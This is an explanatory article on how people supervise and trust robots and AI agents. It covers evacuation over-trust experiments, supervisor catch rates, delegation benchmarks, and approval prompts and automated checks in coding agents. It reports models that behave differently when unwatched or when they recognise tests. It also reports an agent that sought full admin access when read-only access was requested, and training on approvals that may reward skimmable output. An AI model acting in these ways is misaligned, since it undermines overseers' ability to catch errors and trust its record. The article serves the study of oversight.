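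Delegating reduced the number of clicks but did not significantly change how long tasks took. People averaged 10.0 clicks per task with the ordinary interface alone, 8.1 when the assistant was available and 5.7 when told to use it. Average times were 48, 52 and 47 seconds.

### When a language model does the delegating

Software agents also hand work to people and other agents, and have to decide when to rely on them. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven language models on 324 scenarios with imperfect partners. In each scenario, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the partner's work, help the partner or take over. The instructions gave the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate exactly which choice had the lowest expected cost, including the cost of later decisions.

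The last column of the table covers 15 scenarios in which it was worth accepting a higher cost at first to learn more about a partner.

| Model | All three decisions correct | Chose to learn, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 |
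| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 |

The weaker models usually noticed whether a partner was doing well or badly, but often responded with the wrong action. A common mistake was paying for needless tests. A test is worth buying only if its result could change the next decision and the expected saving exceeds the fee. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later costs by only 0.046. In one type of scenario where testing was not worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of 32 cases. Telling models the exact probability that a partner was reliable did not consistently help. In a subset of the scenarios, it corrected four of GPT-6 Luna's six mistakes but led to three new ones.

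The tests are easier than ordinary work in one respect, because they list the partners' failure rates. In ordinary work, an agent has to learn how reliable its partners are, and delegating to them is one way to do so. In one scenario, a model could book the routes recommended by two advisers or rely on one adviser alone. Booking both had a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 against 1.860), but the result showed only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, which reduced the total expected cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Sonnet 5 booked both. In seven pairs of matching scenarios, it chose a formal check every time one was worthwhile, but never chose to learn the same thing by giving a partner work and observing the result.

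## How to test whether trust is deserved

Supervisors may trust an agent highly because it is reliable or only because it seems reliable, and a trust rating doesn't show which. An evaluation has to compare how often the agent is right, how often the supervisor believes it is right, which of its actions the supervisor stops, and how well the team does as a result. In the table-clearing simulations in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, for example, the robot that maximised trust earned the lower score, but an evaluation based on trust alone would have ranked it higher.

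### Two supervisors with the same intervention rate

Suppose an agent carries out 100 actions and gets 10 of them wrong. Ana and Ben each supervise the same 100 actions and each intervene 10 times. Ana stops 1 error and 9 good actions, while Ben stops 8 errors and 2 good actions. Their intervention rates are both 10 per cent. Two other rates show the difference:

catch rate = errors stopped / all errors

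false-stop rate = good actions stopped / all good actions

To compare results as well, suppose each intervention takes 2 minutes and always corrects an error, and each uncorrected error wastes 20 minutes (all the numbers are invented).

| | Ana | Ben | No supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 1/10 = 10% | 8/10 = 80% | 0% |
| False-stop rate | 9/90 = 10% | 2/90 = 2% | 0% |
| Time lost | 200 min | 60 min | 200 min |

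Ana's two rates are equal, as we would expect if she had picked ten actions at random. Her interventions save as much time as they take, so the team would do just as well without her.

Ana's trust could still look perfectly calibrated. Suppose she expects every action to have a 90 per cent chance of being right, which matches the agent's overall record. But 80 of the actions were routine, with 2 errors, and 20 were hard, with 8 errors. A measure of calibration that separates types of task would reveal the problem:

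calibration gap = Σ sₖ · |bₖ − rₖ|

For each type of task k, s is its share of the work, b is the success rate the supervisor expects, and r is the agent's real success rate. The gap is the sum of s × |b − r| over all task types. Ana's gap is 0.8 × |0.90 − 0.975| + 0.2 × |0.90 − 0.60| = 0.12, although her overall estimate of 0.90 is correct.

This gap matters because an intervention saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 2/20, or 10 per cent. Ana estimates the chance of an error at exactly 10 per cent for every action, so she has no reason to stop one rather than another. A supervisor who knew the two success rates would stop all 20 hard actions and lose 80 minutes. Ben loses only 60, so he must also be able to tell good actions from bad ones of the same type.

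These rates are hard to measure. A reliable agent makes few errors, so estimates are imprecise. A supervisor who catches 8 out of 10 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Researchers can plant extra errors, but people may watch more closely when errors are common. It is also hard to tell whether an intervention was needed, because nobody sees what the agent would have done next. Researchers can replay the moment in a simulator without the intervention, but in real work someone usually has to judge whether it was needed.

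### The area under the trust curve

A single rating after the work is only a snapshot of trust, and Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, object that it also gives extra weight to the beginning and end of a run. The running total of "trust gained" and "trust lost" reports, which Xu later adapted, gives a curve over time. Munjal Desai summarised it by the area under the curve:

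area = Δ · (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

T is the running total after each of the n reports, and Δ is the time between reports. Desai and colleagues lowered the robot's reliability at different points in a run and found that ratings taken afterwards did not show the trust people had lost when reliability dropped early.

An invented example shows how the area can reveal such a loss. A supervisor makes ten reports, one a minute, of which three are "trust lost" and seven are "unchanged". The total ends at −3 no matter when the losses occur, but the area is −27 if they come in the first three reports and −6 if they come in the last three.

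The same arithmetic makes early and late failures hard to compare. Each loss stays in the total until a "trust gained" report cancels it, so an early loss counts for longer. An early failure can therefore produce a smaller area than a late one, even if both upset the supervisor equally. A rating at the end gives late failures too much weight if people mostly remember what happened last.

A larger weakness is that the formula has no term for the robot's reliability. If a supervisor trusts a failing robot throughout, the area under the trust curve is large, which looks like success. An earlier experiment, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), found that people's trust was tied more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance, so the curve can't be used to measure reliability either. Comparing trust with reliability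 would require putting both on the same scale, but a total of button presses has no natural maximum.

In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people commanded a robot arm that sorted cargo on a simulated space station, and could report their trust at any time by moving a slider. The arm's performance changed from trial to trial, so the experimenters could compare reported trust with performance. But if someone doesn't move the slider, their trust may be steady or they may be too busy to report a change.

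### The evacuation experiment

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on over-trust in robots, which measured what people did. A robot led each participant to a conference room. It guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment badly. It went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* A hidden researcher was steering the robot.

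Participants then filled in a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although the door they had come in by was marked with exit signs and lay in another direction.

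Another 16 people took part in smaller follow-up studies with worse failures. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 used the marked exit. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 40 followed or stayed with the robot, one more than in Robinette's count. These were 27 of the 29 people who had seen a failure and all 13 who had not.

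The researchers had expected the earlier mistakes to put people off, and considered several explanations for why they did not:

- The robot became an authority figure under time pressure.
- People become passive in emergencies and accept directions.
- Participants believed the robot's label, "Emergency Guide Robot", despite its mistakes at a related task.
- Many did not notice the exit sign, so they may not have realised they had a choice.
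- They did not feel in real danger, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment.
- They were being polite, or were young students who readily trust technology.

A participant who follows a robot may over-trust it, or may want to finish the experiment without believing that the robot knows the way out. Wagner and colleagues define trust as requiring a choice, so they concede that the situation might not have involved trust if participants saw no alternative. When asked, 81 per cent of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but they may have inferred this from having just followed it.

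Following the robot in the main experiment may also not have been a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway people had come in by, so the robot's advice to go the other way was plausible. The dark room is better evidence of over-trust because the robot's advice was visibly bad, but few people faced that test. Robinette and colleagues, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, reported that only errors during the emergency itself persuaded anyone not to follow the robot.

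The main experiment also cannot show that earlier mistakes had no effect. Even if they had reduced each person's chance of following from 100 to 85 per cent, there would still have been about a one in eight chance that all 13 people who saw them followed.

### Repeating the evacuation in virtual buildings

Before the smoke experiment, the same researchers had tested robot guides online and found that bad guidance did reduce trust. In one version, people had to escape from a virtual maze to "survive". After a single failure, the share who chose to follow the robot fell by 50 per cent, and the share who reported trusting it fell by about as much. The researchers tried to recreate such results in the physical experiment, but its results contradicted them.

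Later virtual trials again found that people responded to mistakes. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports how many people followed one robot that led them all the way or a series of robots that pointed the way.

| What participants saw | Followed a robot that led them | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
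| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

The crowd had a larger effect than the mistake. The 2016 participants had no crowd to follow, so their result may not apply to a busy building. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that a robot's explanations made people more willing to follow it against a crowd, which is an improvement only if the robot's route is better than the crowd's.

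Wagner reports "mixed results" from physical checks of the laboratory's simulations. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* found closer agreement when it compared people's behavior in matching physical and virtual-reality buildings. An alarm sounded while participants were reading, and a robot tried to lead them past familiar exits to a distant one. Their choice of exit, evacuation time and trust were similar in both settings. A virtual-reality headset may therefore be a better substitute for a building than an online maze, although neither the physical nor the virtual experiment put anyone in danger.

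Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, designed a virtual-reality test that addresses some objections to the 2016 experiment. Before the emergency, participants explore a building freely, learn that any visible exit works and lead the robot out by one they choose, so they know they have alternatives. In a second building, the robot gets lost twice before a gunman attacks. It then advises participants to hide and tries to lead them towards the gunman, past exits that others have used to escape. In a comparison group, the robot switches itself off, which shows what people do without its advice. The 2016 experiment had no such group, so it cannot show how many people would have taken the back exit anyway.

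### Videos, hidden operators and low stakes

The doubts about the evacuation experiment apply to much of the research on trust in robots. Many experiments show people a video or simulation instead of a physical robot, which is cheap and makes it easy to recruit hundreds of participants. Whether this matters seems to depend on the research question. Wagner reports that people understood a robot's pointing gestures about equally well in simulation, on video and in person. But Rezaei Khavas cites studies in which people were more willing to obey a robot that was physically present, even when its requests were irrational. Wagner and colleagues describe one in which people threw books in the bin when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it spoke over a video link.

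*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent experiment in which participants decided whether people in images were enemies or civilians, and a robot then agreed or disagreed. The experiment found no difference between a robot in the room and one on a screen. According to UC Merced's *Study* (2024), about two-thirds of participants let the robot change their minds, although the researchers had told them it could be wrong.

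This experiment tests over-trust more clearly than the evacuation did, because the robot's advice was random, so its reliability was known. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time alone will be right only 50 per cent of the time if they give way whenever a random adviser disagrees.

In some experiments, a hidden operator controls the robot, a method researchers call "Wizard of Oz". It lets every participant see the same failure, but the researchers choose which failures occur, so the experiment cannot establish how reliable a working robot would be. The pilot study *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* avoided this problem by letting the robot run the whole conversation while the researcher waited outside. However, the robot had trouble understanding some people's speech, which weakened the main result and showed why researchers like to use hidden operators.

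That session took about 30 minutes, and many other sessions are shorter. *Understanding the effects of robots' errors on people's trust in HRI* had people return to a physical robot over three weeks, which gives first impressions time to fade, but only six people took part. The companion study had 154 participants, who met the robot in an interactive storyboard.

Recruiting students is also convenient but limits what the results show. Most of the 42 people in the evacuation experiment were college students, and Xu's drone trials recruited from a single computer science school. Wagner also warns that word of a fake emergency spreads quickly among students, so researchers have to finish within a few days. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) included several older adults among nearly 70 people who heard an unannounced alarm in a real building.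 To build better simulations, the researchers recorded how people moved, but they didn't report how many followed the robot. Studies of software agents can recruit more widely, as one test of approval prompts did with 1,053 people.

Low stakes are the hardest problem to avoid, because ethics boards rightly stop researchers from endangering people. Money is a weak substitute for danger. In one online maze, Wagner and colleagues offered participants a bonus of up to $1, on top of about $2 in pay, for getting out quickly. After bad guidance, many people reported less trust in the robot but used it again because they thought it was better than no guide. Without their ratings, they would have seemed to trust it.

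Virtual reality can make a threat more vivid. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring grip strength and pupil size to see whether people are actually alarmed. Holbrook's team was also adding a suit that uses electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries hurt.

Another way to avoid the problem is to study people who don't know they are in an experiment. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot waited outside a locked student residence and asked passers-by to let it in. Fifteen people recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, and thirteen of them let it in anyway. They cannot have been trying to complete an experiment, but their behaviour still doesn't show that they trusted the robot, because they may have found it awkward to refuse.

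### From observed work to unobserved work

Even a perfect record of what an agent has done covers only the work it was given. Suppose an agent completes 100 jobs without a failure, of which 95 were easy and 5 hard. After n jobs without a failure, the highest failure rate that would still produce such a record one time in twenty is

limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 jobs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 per cent. For the 5 hard jobs alone, it is 45 per cent, so the agent might fail at nearly half of all hard jobs. The agent would have to complete 59 hard jobs in a row without a failure to bring that limit below 5 per cent. If all 100 jobs had been easy, the record would set no limit on the failure rate for hard ones.

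Good supervision can make this problem worse. In the earlier example, a supervisor who takes over all 20 hard actions leaves the agent with 80 routine ones, of which it gets 78 right. Its recorded success rate is then 97.5 per cent, although it would have been only 90 per cent if the agent had done all the work. If the supervisor relies on this record and hands over the hard actions too, the agent will get 40 per cent of them wrong. A fair test therefore has to include enough hard tasks and let the agent fail at them safely.

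Watching can distort the record too. If w is the share of the work that the supervisor watches, the agent's overall error rate is

e = w · e(watched) + (1 − w) · e(unwatched)

If an agent works the same way whether or not anyone is watching, checking a random sample of its jobs gives an estimate of its error rate in both watched and unwatched jobs. But Zahedi and colleagues' robot chose different plans when its supervisor was less likely to be watching. Suppose such an agent makes errors in 1 per cent of watched jobs and 20 per cent of unwatched ones, and the supervisor watches 23 per cent of the time, as the most trusting people in that experiment did. The supervisor sees an error rate of 1 per cent, but the rate across all jobs is nearly 16 per cent. Watching more jobs in the same way would make the estimate of the 1 per cent rate more precise, but it would not reveal the error rate in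 unwatched jobs.

To estimate how often an agent makes errors when unwatched, evaluators have to record all its work and choose which jobs to inspect only after the agent has finished them. The record must not depend on the agent's own account, and the agent must not be able to predict which jobs will be inspected. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that language models can often recognise when they are being tested, and that some behave differently when they do. A low error rate in a test that such a model can recognise is weak evidence about its ordinary work, so evaluators also need to inspect jobs that the model had no reason to think were tests.

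## Approving the actions of software agents

Inspecting a job after the agent has finished works well if someone can still correct the mistakes, but it does not help if the agent has deleted the only copy of a company's customer records. Many software agents therefore stop before certain actions and show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse that one action.

### Where a person can step in

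People who supervise a software agent in 2026 can usually change its plan before work starts, approve or refuse single actions, interrupt it while it is working, and review the finished result. Magentic-UI, the browser agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, supports all four. Some products offer more than one kind of approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a person can confirm an action or take control of it and change its details before it runs.

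A supervisor can catch different mistakes by reviewing an agent's plan, approving individual actions, interrupting the agent, or reviewing its work afterwards. Suppose an agent plans to free disk space by deleting old log files. The plan looks sensible but doesn't show which folder the agent will empty. The approval prompt does, which helps if the supervisor knows where the logs are. A supervisor who relies on interrupting the agent has to notice the deletion within seconds, and a review afterwards may only reveal that the wrong files are gone.

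Much of the 2026 evidence concerns Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to classify about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Manual mode therefore requires people to approve the kind of decision they have mostly left to the agent.

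### The argument for approval

The argument that human approval makes an agent safe assumes that the agent asks before every risky action, and that the person reads the prompt, can tell whether the action would do harm, and refuses if it would. If all of this holds, harmful actions don't go ahead.

Each premise can be mostly true and the conclusion still fail, because the chances multiply:

P(harmful action stopped) = P(prompt appears) × P(person reads it) × P(person recognises the harm) × P(person refuses)

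Each probability applies only if the earlier steps went well. If all four are 80 per cent, the person stops only 41 per cent of harmful actions.

Permission prompts are often absent because people have switched them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these prompts. It also reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

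### Do people read the prompts?

Claude Code's users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic concludes that many people approve single actions by reflex and review plans more carefully.

The two rates are weak evidence of this by themselves. If only three actions in a hundred deserve refusal, a careful reader will also approve 97 per cent. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design, whereas they have little reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder.

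Anthropic's experiment gives better evidence, because the researchers knew which action was harmful. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the commands. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

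The article also reports how the two sets of decisions overlapped. The figures 137 and 110 in the table follow from its totals by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The two safeguards together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, barely more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

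Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering many prompts. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this drop, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones. Fatigue explains at most part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. An agent that only asked less often would therefore still get most of them approved.

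Anthropic published these results while arguing for a new default in its own product. The experiment also differed from ordinary work in ways that could have biased the result in either direction. The testers may have approved actions more readily because they had no code of their own to protect and approving was the quickest way to continue. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this often makes people more careful.

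The comparison also gives no false-stop rate, so a check that blocked a lot of harmless work would look just as good. In its article, Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the check is useful without slowing legitimate work. But the figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. A language model graded the harm.

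These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose, hypothetically, that the systems flag one manual session in 1,000 and three automatic sessions in 1,000. Manual approval would then have 6.3 harmful sessions per 100,000 and the automatic check would have 7.2, which reverses the ranking. People also chose their own mode. If those working on the most sensitive systems kept manual approval, manual approval would look worse for that reason alone.

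### Judging a plan, a step or an argument

Reading an approval prompt helps only if the person can tell a good action from a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could only watch. The six tasks included repaying a credit card, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

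| Task | Agent alone | People edited the plan | People checked each step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing helped with the currency exchange, where the plan had combined two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one. But people also edited plans that needed no changes, and the three plans that started at 5 out of 5 fell to between 4.3 and 4.8. Checking each step helped with the trip, because the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. But more than three-quarters of the people who checked every step still got a wrong result.

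Being involved did not make people's trust more accurate either. Between 79 and 97 per cent of the people who could not edit the plans said they trusted each of the three flawed plans. He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans misled these people.

That conclusion is too strong for some of the tasks, because the researchers judged trust in a plan by the quality of its text. The plan for repaying the credit card scored only 3, but the agent working alone still succeeded 78 per cent of the time, so people who expected success were usually right. The plan for the trip scored 5 and nearly always led to a wrong result, yet trusting it counted as correct. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing trust in the outcome with the actual outcome. It also showed no significant difference between the four groups, and people in each were right about 65 per cent of the time.

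Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and current agents write better plans. That may make human editing less useful, since people made the sound plans worse. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, so people are willing to push back on a plan even when they are poor judges of it. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans, but that may not show that they judge plans well.

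Experts may judge better, but they can also adopt an agent's view without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to study a dataset with a programming agent and recommend a policy. Four of the analytical decisions had two defensible options each. A coin flip, which the specialists did not know about, determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

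Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises a trial in which 77 per cent of participants afterwards repeated an agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The paper contrasts these results with the usual assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter.

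Both options were reasonable, so the specialists were not making mistakes when they agreed, and the trial doesn't show that they would have accepted a harmful option. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). But if a person's choice depends heavily on which option the agent favours, their approval adds little independent judgement. A clearer record of the agent's work may not solve the problem, since the redesigned trace that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more.

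### Wanting the chance to refuse

The last premise is that people refuse when they should. Someone with doubts may still click "approve" because a refusal delays work they want finished. The person approving a software agent's actions is usually also its user, unlike a safety inspector who gains nothing from a quick job.

People still value being able to reject an agent's actions. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students used it to find a date in a folder, email a professor, compare internships, plan a schedule and check which version of an assignment to submit. The agent sent the email without showing a preview. After each task, the students gave ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

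| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk of the email task, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which a person regrets that the agent acted without their approval even though it did the job competently. Eight students had a milder form of this reaction when the agent surprised them by saving the schedule as a file without mentioning it.

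The term fits the unannounced file better than the email. At least one student had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still expected the agent to pause first. That student objected more to losing a last chance to change the instructions than to the agent exceeding them.

The researchers suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, not simply when the stakes are high. The assignment had higher stakes than the email, but the agent only recommended a file and left the submission to the student. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes because the two tasks differed in several ways. The email also had the lowest success rating, so its quality may explain some of the lost trust.

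Pochampally and colleagues propose previews before irreversible or public actions, separate permissions for different kinds of action, and a visible log of the files an agent touches. Their results support having an agent ask before it sends an email and search files without asking. The results do not show how carefully the students would have read the preview, especially after approving fifty others.

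### What experienced users do

If approval prompts work poorly, people may do better to let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. A study Anthropic published in February 2026 suggests that many users move towards this as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

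Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Those who approve each action have little need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run step in when something goes wrong. The company's figures on expertise offer some support for this interpretation, since they show that giving an agent more freedom can go together with good results. In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert in the subject, the agent took about 12 actions per instruction, compared with 5 for novices. By Anthropic's strictest measure, 15 per cent of novice sessions succeeded, against 28 to 33 per cent of sessions where the user had at least intermediate knowledge.

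But someone who has used Claude Code 750 times may still know little about the database it is changing. A language model also produced both the expertise and success ratings from the same transcripts, and neither rating measured how many harmful actions the user stopped.

The other reading is that people grow complacent. They stop checking because nothing has gone wrong lately, and notice only the more obvious failures. More frequent interruptions do not rule this out, because only 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Users also interrupted because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 per cent), or because they already had enough help (7 per cent). If the 32 per cent holds for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in about three turns out of a hundred. On Anthropic's public programming interface, some form of human oversight covered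 87 per cent of the actions in simple tasks but only 67 per cent in complex ones.

The rise in automatic approval may also have little to do with trust. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's text, points out that Claude Code then asked users to approve every action by default, so some may just have learned how to change the setting. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

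Both readings predict more automatic approval, and both are consistent with more interruptions. To tell them apart, researchers would need to plant errors in the work of new and experienced users and compare how many each group stops. The tester experiment did not make that comparison, but its results suggest that answering more prompts within a session doesn't make people better at spotting danger.

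Interrupting an agent at the right moment also requires people to watch it. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily and often had to wait up to several minutes for them. Ten said they often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it search the wrong folder. But most found the record of its work hard to follow, and watching felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work during waits, and seven also turned to their phones or social media. They then lost track of what the agent was doing.

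Pu and colleagues built a second chat window that shows decisions the agent has made without being told to and suggests what to consider next. Sixteen people used an agent with and without it to make a web application or a video. With the extra window, they spent less time away from the task and noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to the main conversation. A tool like this could help people interrupt the agent for better reasons, but it uses some of the attention the agent was supposed to save.

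### Does supervising agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these failures result from how companies design and deploy agents. Supervisors have to pursue their own goals, follow a fast stream of technical detail and judge each request as an expert would. Since most requests are harmless, supervisors fall back on quick habits. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the skill they need to recognise unusual mistakes. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation", in which operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as the system becomes more capable.

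They also argue that approvals can create a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of good work and use it to train the next version of an agent. Tired users approve confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, so training on their approvals rewards agents for producing more of both. This makes careful review even harder and the next round of approvals even less informative. Developers can cause this without intending to if they measure approval when they want correct work.

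Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, including the following:

- People record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents related changes together, instead of asking about each one.
- Software checks whatever doesn't need human judgement.
- Organisations plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and give those who miss them a break or more training.
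- Supervisors take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- The person who approves an action is not someone who benefits from it.

The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. In the tester experiment, catch rates were lower late in a session. The paper's argument that skills decline relies on research into other uses of automation and AI, and on workers' own accounts. One study it cites measured brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, a very different task from supervising an agent. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility and does not measure it in any product.

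Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that users of a search engine assess the pages it returns, while users of an agent must authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They accept that better tools would help, but argue that no interface can prevent fatigue after hours of reviewing or give people knowledge they lack. They concede that their own remedies have drawbacks, since tracking how long people spend on each approval is a form of workplace surveillance and users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

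### Automated checks in the person's place

Anthropic has responded to approval fatigue by having an automated check handle most approvals instead of people. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, in which case the agent looks for another approach. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started with this check unless the user had set a different default. On 22 October, the company announced that it would make the check the default in most of its Claude apps on the same plans the following week.

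The case for this check is strong when the action itself makes the danger plain. Its catch rate in the experiment stayed level however long the session lasted. Anthropic also reports that when it asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the check detected the mismatch. A person in a hurry could easily approve such an action, because it would have provided the access they wanted.

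Removing prompts also lets agents do more, which gives them more chances to cause harm. In the experiment, testers let 910 dangerous commands through and the check let through 116. At those rates, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under the check for as many to get through as under manual approval. Anthropic says that business users of auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes, which is far less than an eightfold increase. But that figure doesn't count the actions behind each change, and the calculation assumes that the commands missed by the testers and by the check are equally harmful.

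An automated check is less suited to decisions that depend on what the person wants. A check for dangerous actions would not have stopped the student's email, because it was harmless, and only the student could know that they wanted to add a sentence.

Few people in the dispute think agents should ask for approval of every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft told a US government consultation that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, while Perplexity and Anthropic identified approval fatigue as a central weakness. The Decoder adds that Anthropic opposes rules requiring approval of every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that position, but its experiment supports the position. Mitchell and colleagues also want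 software to do routine checks, but they disagree with Anthropic about how much to leave to such checks. They want the checks to supplement a human reviewer, and they want designers to protect that reviewer's attention.

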